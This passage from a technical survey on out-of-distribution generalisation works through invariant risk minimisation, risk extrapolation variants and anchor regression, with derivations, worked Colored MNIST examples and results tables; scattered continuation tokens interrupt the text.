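| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Training could drive this penalty towards zero without making the representation any more invariant. Dividing the representation by 100 and multiplying the classifier by 100, for example, leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty by a factor of 10,000. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$. This loses nothing in principle, since a flexible enough $\Phi$ can do whatever the classifier would have done.

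They then show that the fixed classifier can be as simple as the number 1. For linear models with convex risks, a weight vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some choice of representation and classifier if and only if

$$v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when one scales all the predictions up or down together. So $\Phi$ can output the prediction itself, and the penalty only has to check whether multiplying that output by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk. The same check works for other convex losses, which gives the final objective:

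$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

In Colored MNIST, this penalty can detect a network's reliance on colour. Suppose a network outputs the log-odds of label 1 as $+a$ for red images and $-a$ for green ones. The correct $a$ is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ in one training environment and $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ in the other, so every non-zero $a$ needs rescaling in at least one of them. A network that uses only the digit can output $\pm\ln 3=\pm1.10$, which is correct in both.

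The penalty on colour is small, though. On the pooled data, the best colour rule has $a=1.73$. Summed over the two environments, its penalty is only 0.015, and its cross-entropy risk is 0.28 lower than the digit rule's. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for this colour rule than for the digit rule until $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

In the three-variable example, two environments are enough to single out the causal rule. For a linear rule $aX_1+bX_2$, the penalty is zero when

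$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0 .$$

This can hold at two different values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. That leaves the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero, and the risk term is lower for the causal rule.

Under squared error, each environment's condition describes an ellipsoid through the origin, and the candidates are the points where all the ellipsoids meet. These points may be disconnected, so which one training reaches can depend on where it starts. They can also include predictors that violate the original constraint, because rescaling the output is only one way to improve a classifier. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, add that a zero gradient is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal classifier, since in deep learning it may occur at a maximum of the risk.

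### One training step

Training with IRMv1 needs only a few lines more than ordinary training. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment and compute the output of $\Phi$ for each example.
2. Multiply the outputs by the dummy classifier $w=1.0$ and compute the losses. Their average estimates the environment's risk.
3. Split each batch into two halves. For each half, differentiate the average loss with respect to $w$, and multiply the two derivatives together.
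4. Add up the risks, plus $\lambda$ times the products from step 3, over all environments.
5. Update the parameters of $\Phi$ by gradient descent on this total, leaving $w$ at 1.

The split in step 3 gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient. Squaring the derivative from a single batch would overestimate it, because sampling noise makes the square positive even when the true gradient is zero.

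The penalty may need a very large weight. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for the three-variable problem multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda=100{,}000$.

### Regression and Colored MNIST

In their first experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the three-variable example to ten causes and ten effects of the label, and drew 1,000 examples from each of three training environments. They tested eight versions of the problem. Some added hidden variables that influenced the causes, the effects and the label. Some "scrambled" the inputs, so that every observed input mixed causes and effects and no subset of inputs could isolate the causes. The versions also differed in whether the noise in the label or in the effects changed between environments.

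In all eight, IRMv1 estimated the weights of the causes more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction did, and in most, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. These results are for recovering known weights from linear data, where the method's assumptions hold at least roughly.

Colored MNIST tests a neural network on images. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

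| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is slightly higher than the colour rule's 85%, which suggests that the network also memorised some of the noisy labels. IRMv1's test accuracy is within about six percentage points of the greyscale model's, although nothing in its training identifies colour as the unstable feature.

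The drop in training accuracy is unavoidable because the digit rule is less accurate than the colour rule in both training environments. The colour rule therefore also scores higher on held-out data from those environments, which makes it hard to choose $\lambda$ without test data.

The four-point gap between IRMv1's training and test accuracy indicates that it still uses colour a little. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output for each environment. The curves lay much closer together than under ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few examples to estimate them from.

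A recent experiment showed the same trade-off in text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a fixed language model, using three datasets of book reviews, news articles and film plots. They added three kinds of shortcut to each dataset: one caused by the label, one that shared a hidden cause with the label, and one created by how they selected the examples. For the first kind, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test time.

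In all nine combinations, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data and 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate when the shortcut reversed. The result covers a strong reversal in a known direction, in environments the researchers built to differ clearly in the shortcut's strength. Lopez-Paz himself judged that, across the wider evidence, support for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited".

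### The claim to extrapolate

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that robust methods such as group DRO generalise to interpolations of the training environments, whereas learning invariances makes extrapolation possible. In the three-variable example, they write, group DRO gives a predictor that works well for values of $\sigma$ between those in training, while IRM's predictor works well for all $\sigma$.

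The example does not fully support the claim. With training variances of 10 and 20, group DRO chooses the rule $\tfrac{1}{21}X_1+\tfrac{20}{21}X_2$, whose error is $(\sigma^2+400)/441$. The causal rule's error is $\sigma^2$, which is larger whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.91. So if only $\sigma$ shifts, group DRO extrapolates better over most of the range. The causal rule's advantage appears when the effect of $Y$ on $X_2$ changes. If $X_2$ becomes $-Y$ plus noise and $\sigma^2=10$, group DRO's error rises to about 75, while the causal rule's stays at 10.

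A theorem for linear models supports the broader claim. Suppose the label is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus noise independent of them. Suppose also that the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these and other variables, and that some linear map recovers the stable ones from the inputs. If the training environments are numerous and different enough, any linear representation that gives an invariant predictor across them also gives one across all environments. Each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions, so the number of environments required grows with the number of inputs.

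Unlike the corresponding result for invariant causal prediction, this theorem does not assume Gaussian data, a causal graph over the observed inputs or particular kinds of intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to prove a nonlinear version but could not.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, later proved a result that does cover nonlinear models. They assume that the relation between the label and the stable inputs is fixed, and that $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains every distribution with that relation. A solution to the two-level problem then has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk under four conditions:

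- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments.
- The training data cover all values of the stable inputs.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as there are stable inputs.
- For regression, the distribution of the label changes continuously with the stable inputs. For classification, more than one label is possible at each of their values.

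The theorem depends mostly on the first condition, which assumes that the training environments already expose every unstable feature. Toyota and Fukumizu note that it is not yet known when this holds in their general setting. Their theorem also applies to an exact solution of the ideal problem, not to IRMv1.

### Later repairs

Several researchers have kept the aim of IRM but pursued it in other ways. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that gives each training environment its own classifier and uses the average of these classifiers for every prediction. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the risk in its own environment.

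Ahuja and colleagues treat invariant risk minimisation as a game in which each environment is a player with its own classifier, and the classifiers are averaged to make predictions. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can reduce its risk by changing its own classifier. If all sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted, each player can move the average to any permitted classifier, so at equilibrium the average must be optimal in every environment. They thus prove that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear models. However, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* that the result for nonlinear models does not guarantee that these predictors generalise to unseen environments. Lu and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a different method, which first recovers hidden variables behind the data, but only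 under further assumptions about how those variables are distributed.

The game is also awkward to train. On a coloured dataset of clothing images, the averaged classifier's accuracy oscillated between about 88%, when it relied on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. Ahuja and colleagues waited until the oscillations were stable, then stopped training in a low-accuracy phase, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. Stopping there requires knowing that lower training accuracy is a good sign.

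Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the penalty. Under squared error, IRMv1 requires a predictor $f$ to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]=\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)^2]$$

in each environment. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so the condition does not force anything to stay the same across environments. Their alternative reverses the roles of label and prediction. It requires the average prediction for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\mid Y]$, to be the same everywhere, and in practice checks only that $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$ is. For linear predictors this is a linear constraint, so the problem is convex. In a small regression example with two training environments, it left only the right solution, whereas IRMv1 had a wrong one with a lower training risk.

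However, the reciprocal method requires a stronger assumption, that neither the label frequencies nor the distribution of the stable features changes between environments. The three-variable example violates this assumption: for the causal rule, $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method would reject the causal rule.

Huh and Baidya also compared two ways of enforcing the constraints. One adds a squared penalty, as IRMv1 usually does. The other, the augmented Lagrangian method, adds a second term whose weight grows while a constraint is violated. The table shows the results of both on Colored MNIST, with standard deviations across runs for test accuracy.

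| Study | Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | IRMv1 | 59.3% | 62.8% ± 9.6 |
| | Game, representation fixed | 63.4% | 59.9% ± 2.7 |
| | Game, representation learned | 64.0% | 49.1% ± 3.4 |
| Huh and Baidya | IRMv1, squared penalty | 73% | 23% ± 16 |
| | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 64% | 66% ± 3 |
| | Reciprocal method, squared penalty | 68% | 63% ± 2 |
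| | Reciprocal method, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 65% ± 2 |

None of the variants improves on the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRMv1, but most give more consistent results. In one study, IRMv1 ranged from 23% to 66% depending only on how it enforced the constraint. With the squared penalty, it often pushed all outputs towards zero, which satisfies the constraint without predicting anything.

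Accuracy alone can also make a predictor look more invariant than it is. If a network gives colour some weight but shape slightly more, shape decides every prediction, and the accuracy is the same as if the network ignored colour. Its confidence still depends on colour, which affects the risk. Under the augmented Lagrangian method, IRMv1 and the reciprocal method have nearly the same test accuracy, but their test risks are 0.69 and 0.64. A risk of 0.69 is no better than assigning both labels a probability of one half. A network trained on data where colour carries no information has a test risk of 0.58.

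Other work changes the shape and weight of the penalty. Lai and Wang show that the squared gradients in IRMv1 amount to a form of total variation, which measures how much a function changes and is widely used to remove noise from images. They propose averaging the absolute gradients and then squaring the average. In image processing, the absolute version preserves sharp edges better, and they argue that in IRM it makes the risk less sensitive to changes of environment.

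Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, also replace the fixed weight $\lambda$ with one that training adjusts. A second set of parameters sets the weight to maximise the penalty, while $\Phi$ is trained to minimise the sum of risk and penalty. This outperformed the fixed-weight version in most of their experiments. They attribute the fixed-weight version's failures to an inflexible penalty and to training environments that are not diverse enough, but an adjustable weight addresses only the first problem. If a shortcut is equally reliable in every training environment, its penalty can be zero, and changing the weight then has no effect.

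## Risk extrapolation

Invariant risk minimisation tests whether the same classifier is optimal in every environment, whereas risk extrapolation (REx) compares only the risks. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) assume in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* that test environments will differ from the training environments in the same ways as these differ from one another, but perhaps by much more. A larger shift of the same kind could greatly raise a predictor's risk if that risk already varies between the training environments, but should leave it unchanged if it is equal in all of them.

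### Negative weights as magnified differences

Risk is linear in the distribution, so a predictor's risk on a mixture of training environments is the weighted average of its risks on each one. The same formula gives its risk outside the convex hull of those environments, where some weights are negative.

The test environment of Colored MNIST has a weight of 8 on the training environment with 20% colour disagreement and −7 on the one with 10%, which amounts to adding seven times their difference to the former. Applied to the colour rule's training errors, these weights give

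$$8\times 0.20 - 7\times 0.10 = 0.90 .$$

This is exactly the colour rule's test error, computed from training risks alone. For the digit rule, the same weights give $8\times0.25-7\times0.25=0.25$, which is also correct. The calculation works because the test environment lies on the line through the two training environments. The weights also multiply any sampling error in the measured risks.

### MM-REx

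Nobody knows in advance how far the shift will go, or in which direction along the line. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) therefore minimises the worst weighted sum of the $m$ training risks, where the weights sum to 1 and none is below a chosen minimum $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\min_f\;\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_{e}\lambda_e R^e(f)
=\min_f\;\Big[(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f)\Big].$$

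In the worst case, every environment gets the minimum weight except the one with the highest risk, which gets all the remaining weight. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is group DRO. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the objective penalizes differences between the risks more heavily, and in the limit it is finite only for predictors with equal risks.

With two environments the objective is the average risk plus a multiple of the difference:

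$$\tfrac12\big(R^1+R^2\big)+\big(\tfrac12-\lambda_{\min}\big)\,\big|R^1-R^2\big| .$$

The MM-REx objective equals $0.2-0.1\lambda_{\min}$ for the colour rule in Colored MNIST and 0.25 for the digit rule, regardless of $\lambda_{\min}$. The digit rule therefore has the lower objective when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. The colour rule's objective is 0.3 at $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ and 0.9 at $\lambda_{\min}=-7$.

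A network trained on cross-entropy can also combine colour and shape. With unlimited data, the best network for a $\lambda_{\min}$ just below −0.5 gives colour slightly less weight than shape, so shape decides every prediction. The best network uses shape alone only when $\lambda_{\min}$ reaches −3. The weights 4 and −3 then describe an environment with 50% disagreement, where colour carries no information. The shape-only network has the same risk everywhere on the line.

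### V-REx, and why risk may rise in the easiest environment

Krueger and colleagues found a variant simpler, more stable and more effective in practice. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) adds the variance of the training risks to their sum:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{e}R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives ERM for environments of equal size, and a very large $\beta$ makes equalising the risks the main goal. With error rates as the risks, the colour rule's objective is $0.3+0.0025\beta$ and the digit rule's is 0.5, so the digit rule has the lower objective when $\beta$ exceeds 80.

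With two environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx the squared difference. The gradient of the squared penalty changes smoothly as the risks approach each other, whereas the gradient of the absolute penalty jumps when the order of the risks reverses. This may explain why V-REx trained more reliably.

Equalising risks can mean making predictions worse where they are best. Moving from the colour rule to the digit rule raises the error from 20% to 25% in the harder environment and from 10% to 25% in the easier one. Any further gain in the easier environment alone would widen the gap. The gradient of V-REx shows how training brings this about, as *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) works out. In the notation above, the gradient of each environment's risk has the weight

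$$1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R^e-\bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. If the two risks are 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are $1-0.05\beta$ and $1+0.05\beta$. Above $\beta=20$ the first weight is negative, so each training step pushes the risk in the easier environment up. The paper suggests that this may also undo memorisation, since memorising one environment's examples lowers the risk there and nowhere else.

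*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from the idea of extrapolating risks. This is true of the V-REx objective, but its gradient has the same structure as risk extrapolation. At $\beta=100$, the two weights are −4 and 6. Dividing them by their sum gives −2 and 3, the weights that MM-REx uses with $\lambda_{\min}=-2$. Unlike the weights in MM-REx, those in V-REx become more equal as the risks converge.

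The method is still in use. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses it as a baseline. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies the method's penalty to language models, to find directions in a model's internal activations that indicate a concept equally well in every environment.

### Extrapolated distributions with negative probabilities

A mixture of distributions is always a distribution, but a combination with negative weights may not be. MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ also allows a weight of 8 on the environment with 10% disagreement and −7 on the one with 20%. These weights would correspond to an environment in which colour disagrees with the label −60% of the time. The weighted sum of risks can still be computed, but it isn't the risk in any possible environment.

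The impossible environment does no harm here because it understates the colour rule's risk and so does not affect the maximum. In general, though, subtracting one convex training risk from another can produce a non-convex objective, which is harder to minimise. Krueger and colleagues leave open how much this affects the solutions.

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for linear predictors that avoids the problem. Under squared error, a linear rule's risk depends only on the averages of the squares and products of the inputs and label. The method replaces the difference between the risks in two training environments with a convex function that is never negative. The average of the two risks plus $\gamma/2$ times this function equals the worst risk over a defined class of genuine distributions, and the class grows with $\gamma$.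 The result does not require a causal model or a linear relation in the data.

However, the guarantee can be very conservative, because the class includes distributions in which the relation between cause and label has changed. In the three-variable example with $\sigma^2=10$, suppose $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise in one environment and $2Y$ plus noise in the other. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches $\hat Y=2X_1$, which has an error of 20 in both environments, while the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error of 10. Berarducci and colleagues show that the limit is the causal rule under further conditions, one of which is that the average product of each input with the causal rule's residual is the same in every environment. This condition fails here because $X_2$ contains twice as much of the label's noise in the second environment.

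### When equal risks identify the causes

Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of residuals to match across environments. REx requires only the average loss to match, a much weaker condition, so it is not obvious that REx can find the causes of the label. Krueger and colleagues prove two results for predictors that have the lowest risk among all those with exactly equal risks in every environment considered.

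Both results assume that the inputs include every direct cause of the label and that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. They also assume equal noise across inputs, meaning that the best prediction from the causes has the same expected loss at every value of the inputs.

- **Linear models.** The variables follow a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise, and the loss is squared error. If the environments include three distinct interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value, the predictor's weights are the causal coefficients.
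- **General models.** The structural causal model may have any form, and the environments include every possible intervention on the inputs. The loss must be one that only the true probabilities minimise, such as cross-entropy. The predictor then outputs the true distribution of the label given its causes, at every input.

The number three comes from a property of quadratic equations. In the three-variable example, fixing $X_2$ at $x$ gives the rule $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ an error of

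$$10(1-w_1)^2+10+w_2^2x^2 .$$

The values $x=1$ and $x=-1$ give the same error whatever the weights, so comparing the errors under two interventions may give no information about the weights. A quadratic in $x$ can take the same value at most twice, so a third value of $x$ gives a different error unless $w_2=0$. The proof applies this argument to the furthest downstream input whose weight is wrong.

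For ten inputs, the linear theorem requires 30 environments, each with a precise intervention, and few datasets come close to meeting this requirement. The general theorem requires infinitely many environments, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into the link between equal risks and causes.

In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) relax the linear theorem. Only the label has to be a linear function of its causes, and the environments may differ through any interventions, provided that the causal rule is the only one with minimal, equal risk. They still require the causal rule to have the same risk in every environment, and note that every method that infers causes from equal risks needs this condition.

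Their own method treats environments as random draws and minimises a high quantile of the risk, such as the level that 90% of environments stay below. It estimates the distribution of risks with a smooth curve whose tail extends past the largest training risk. If that curve is Gaussian, the quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Raising the quantile therefore has much the same effect as raising $\beta$ in V-REx, but the quantile is easier to interpret.

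### What the experiments found

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues used the same settings as Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, slightly above IRMv1's 66.9%. They state that their results were tuned on the test set, so the figures are what the method can achieve, not what a user without test data would get. Eastwood and colleagues repeated the comparison both from random weights and from weights already trained with ERM for a while.

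| Method | Krueger and colleagues | Eastwood and colleagues, random start | Eastwood and colleagues, ERM start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Group DRO | 22.3% | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRMv1 | 66.9% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| MM-REx | 66.1% | – | – |
| V-REx | 68.7% | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | – | 53.4% | 71.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

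V-REx barely beats chance when trained from a random initialisation, but nearly matches the greyscale network when trained with ERM first. Krueger and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity and got their best results by increasing the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong too early, the network learns a constant prediction, which equalises the risks but is useless. If the penalty is increased too late, the network has already memorised the training examples, and all the risks are near zero, so the penalty has almost no differences to reduce. They suggest increasing it when overfitting begins, which can be detected without test data, but they derived this advice from Colored MNIST and did not test it elsewhere.

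The case for REx over IRM is stronger when the input distribution also shifts. Suppose a network has error rate $a$ on one kind of image and $b$ on another. The first kind makes up 90% of one environment and 10% of the other, and the second kind makes up the rest. The two risks, $0.9a+0.1b$ and $0.1a+0.9b$, are equal only if $a=b$. REx therefore pushes the network to do equally well on both kinds, which helps keep its risk stable if their proportions shift further. IRM does not, because a change in proportions alone does not alter the relation between features and label.

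Krueger and colleagues tested this on three variants of Colored MNIST, in which the environments also differed in the balance of classes, digits or shades of each colour. V-REx was more accurate than IRMv1 in all three. They also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, no setting brought IRMv1 above 50% accuracy, and V-REx exceeded 50% in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials in the three variants.

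A robotics experiment matches the method's assumption more closely. The researchers trained agents on simulated control tasks, where each observation combined a noisy version of the robot's state with a clean copy of part of it. They multiplied the copy by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by 3 at test, which is a stronger shift in the same direction. They tuned the settings on one task and evaluated the agents on two others, where V-REx outperformed ERM and IRMv1.

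With real financial data, the advantage disappeared. The task was to predict from 37 indicators whether a company's value would rise in the following year, with each year as an environment. Across 20 combinations of years, average accuracy was 55.5% for V-REx, 55.3% for IRMv1 and 54.6% for ERM, and the differences were not significant.

The equal-risk and equal-classifier conditions can also be combined. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) studies a reduced version of Colored MNIST in which colour and shape are each a single bit. Some predictors that satisfy IRMv1 in this setting are not invariant, but those that also have equal risks across environments are exactly the invariant ones.

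### When environments differ in inherent noise

Equal risks are the wrong target if some environments are harder than others for reasons that no predictor can change. The three-variable example with $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, which IRMv1 solves, shows how badly this can turn out. A rule $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big]+b^2 ,$$

which is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $b=1$ and $a=0$. REx therefore selects $\hat Y=X_2$, a rule that relies on the effect alone. Its error is 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the causal rule. If the relation reverses, so that $X_2$ is $-Y$ plus noise, its error at $\sigma^2=10$ rises to 81, even higher than the 70.3 of least squares.

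Krueger and colleagues found this pattern in the linear problems that Arjovsky and colleagues had used. REx recovered the weights about as well as IRMv1 when only the noise in the effects varied, but did poorly when the noise in the label varied. In one such problem without hidden variables, the average squared error in the weights of the effects was 19.2 for REx and 0.1 for IRMv1. Subtracting each environment's label variance from its risk did not fix this.

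*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method can fail even when each input is equally noisy in every environment, if some inputs are noisier than others and the distribution of the stable features shifts. Suppose the best stable predictor errs on 10% of clear images and 40% of blurred ones. If 80% of images are clear in one environment and 20% in the other, its risks are 16% and 34%, so V-REx penalises it although it is correct, and more data would not change this.

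To fix this, they reweight the examples so that the stable features have the same distribution in both environments, then compare the risks. In this example, giving clear and blurred images equal weight makes both risks 25%. For linear regression, they prove that a predictor with equal reweighted risks cannot use unstable features if there are more environments than unstable features and the environments differ enough. The weights depend on the stable features, which the method has not yet found, so in practice it alternates between estimating how common each value of these features is and training the predictor.

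### Extrapolation as an online game

Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that negative weights are a useful model of extrapolation. They point out that in a single round, the adversary's best choice is always one of a few extreme combinations, which does not reflect how much harder extrapolation should be than interpolation. They therefore study a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, an adversary chooses weights on the environments, and the learner incurs the weighted risk and can then adjust. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round falls to zero.

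For interpolation, where no weight is negative, every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as $\log T$ in the worst case. ERM on all the environments seen so far achieves this rate. Once the adversary may use slightly negative weights, the results are much worse:

- If the adversary can react to the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.
- If the adversary must fix all its choices in advance, achieving such regret is NP-hard. This is the sense in which Rosenfeld and colleagues call extrapolation exponentially harder.
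- With unlimited computing power, regret still grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$, and ERM with random noise added to its objective reaches that rate.

So ERM, or a noisy version of it, is optimal for both tasks in this game. This does not contradict the favourable results for REx, which depend on different assumptions.

The main difference is that regret gives a learner credit for adapting after it has seen the test environments, while REx has to choose one predictor beforehand. Suppose ERM has trained on the two Colored MNIST environments and then meets the test environment in every round. It errs on 90% of images in the first round. Once that round is added to the pooled data, colour disagrees with the label 40% of the time, and ERM switches to the digit rule. After nine rounds it follows colour in reverse and errs on only 10%. A learner that kept to the digit rule would err on 25% throughout,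 so its regret would grow in every later round. The digit rule is still the better choice if the first round has to go well.

The game also includes no stable relation. REx's theorems assume that the label's mechanism is fixed, that the label's causes are among the inputs, and that noise is equal. Together, these assumptions guarantee a predictor with the same risk everywhere. The game does not guarantee that such a predictor exists, so equal training risks may have no bearing on later rounds.

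Finally, the hardness proofs rely on impossible environments, in which some examples have negative probability. The game assumes a loss that is convex on every example, so the risk on any real distribution is also convex. The environments the adversary chooses to make the game hard have non-convex risks, which only negative probabilities can produce. In one proof, the extrapolated squared error falls below zero. The results therefore do not show how hard the game would be if the adversary could extrapolate only to real distributions. Rosenfeld and colleagues take the results as evidence that reweighting the training distributions may be the wrong way to describe a new environment.

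## Stronger shifts in known directions, and shifts in new ones

Risk extrapolation describes a new environment as a weighted combination of the training environments, and some combinations match no real environment. Anchor regression instead describes a new environment by how far and in which direction an outside influence pushes the variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed the method for shifts that are stronger than those in training but still limited. The user chooses the maximum shift strength, and the method minimises the worst error over all shifts up to that strength in the directions found in the training data.

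### The objective

An anchor $A$ is an observed variable that may influence the inputs, the label or their hidden causes, while none of these influences it. It can be an environment label, such as the hospital or the year, or a measured quantity, such as the strength of sunlight. Training requires the anchor, but the finished rule predicts from the inputs alone.

Suppose that environment $e$ supplies a share $w_e$ of the training data, and that all variables have an overall mean of zero. For a linear rule $\hat Y=b^\top X$, let $\mu_e(b)$ be the mean of the residuals in environment $e$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ their variance. The risk in that environment is $\sigma_e^2(b)+\mu_e(b)^2$. Anchor regression gives the two parts different weights:

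$$\min_b\;\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2 .$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ penalises rules whose predictions are systematically too low in some environments and too high in others. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the solution approaches a rule with a mean residual of zero in every environment, if one exists. For a continuous anchor, $\mu_e(b)$ is replaced by the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor can predict.

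The computation needs only a standard least-squares routine, run on data in which the environment means have been multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$ and each example's deviation from its environment's mean is unchanged. With $\gamma=5$, the environment means are 2.24 times as far apart as in the original data.

The method gives extra weight only to the mean residuals, so it doesn't treat a noisy environment as a shifted one, whereas risk extrapolation can. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, proves that the method's guarantee holds even if noise levels differ between training environments. It then applies to test environments whose noise matches the training average.

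### A guarantee for bounded shifts

The guarantee assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor adds a shift to some of the equations. A test environment has a new shift $v$ but the same coefficients and noise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that for every rule $b$, the objective equals a worst-case error:

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)+\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big].$$

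The set $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts that are at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as the root-mean-square training shift in the same direction. It contains no shifts in directions in which the anchor caused no shift during training.

The proof uses linearity. A shift $v$ changes the mean residual in proportion to its size and leaves the variance unchanged. The mean residuals in training therefore show how strongly a given rule responds to each shift. Scaling a shift by $\sqrt\gamma$ scales its mean residual by $\sqrt\gamma$ and the square of that mean by $\gamma$, which is the weight in the objective.

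This argument does not require the causal coefficients, so the guarantee holds even when there are too few environments to identify them. It also holds when the anchor acts directly on the label or on a hidden cause, where invariant causal prediction fails.

The guarantee requires fixed coefficients. In the earlier three-variable example, the effect $X_2$ reversed its dependence on $Y$, and no additive shift of bounded size describes that change. On that example's training environments, anchor regression would also return the pooled least-squares rule for every value of $\gamma$, because all the variables have mean zero in every environment and so every mean residual is zero.

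### An example with an instrument

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single input and a hidden cause $H$:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The anchor $A$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with variance 1. The anchor is an instrument here, meaning it affects $Y$ only through $X$ and is independent of $H$. The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares gives $5/3$ because of the hidden cause $H$.

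In a test environment, a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$. Substituting the equations into the residual gives the error

$$(b-1)^2t^2+(3-b)^2+(b-1)^2+1 .$$

The worst shift of size at most $\sqrt\gamma$ has $t^2=\gamma$. Minimising the error at that value gives the anchor regression coefficient

$$b^\gamma=\frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2},$$

which falls from $5/3$ at $\gamma=1$ to $9/7$ at $\gamma=5$ and approaches the causal value of 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

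| Size of test shift $t$ | Least squares: $0.444t^2+3.22$ | Anchor, $\gamma=5$: $0.082t^2+4.02$ | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

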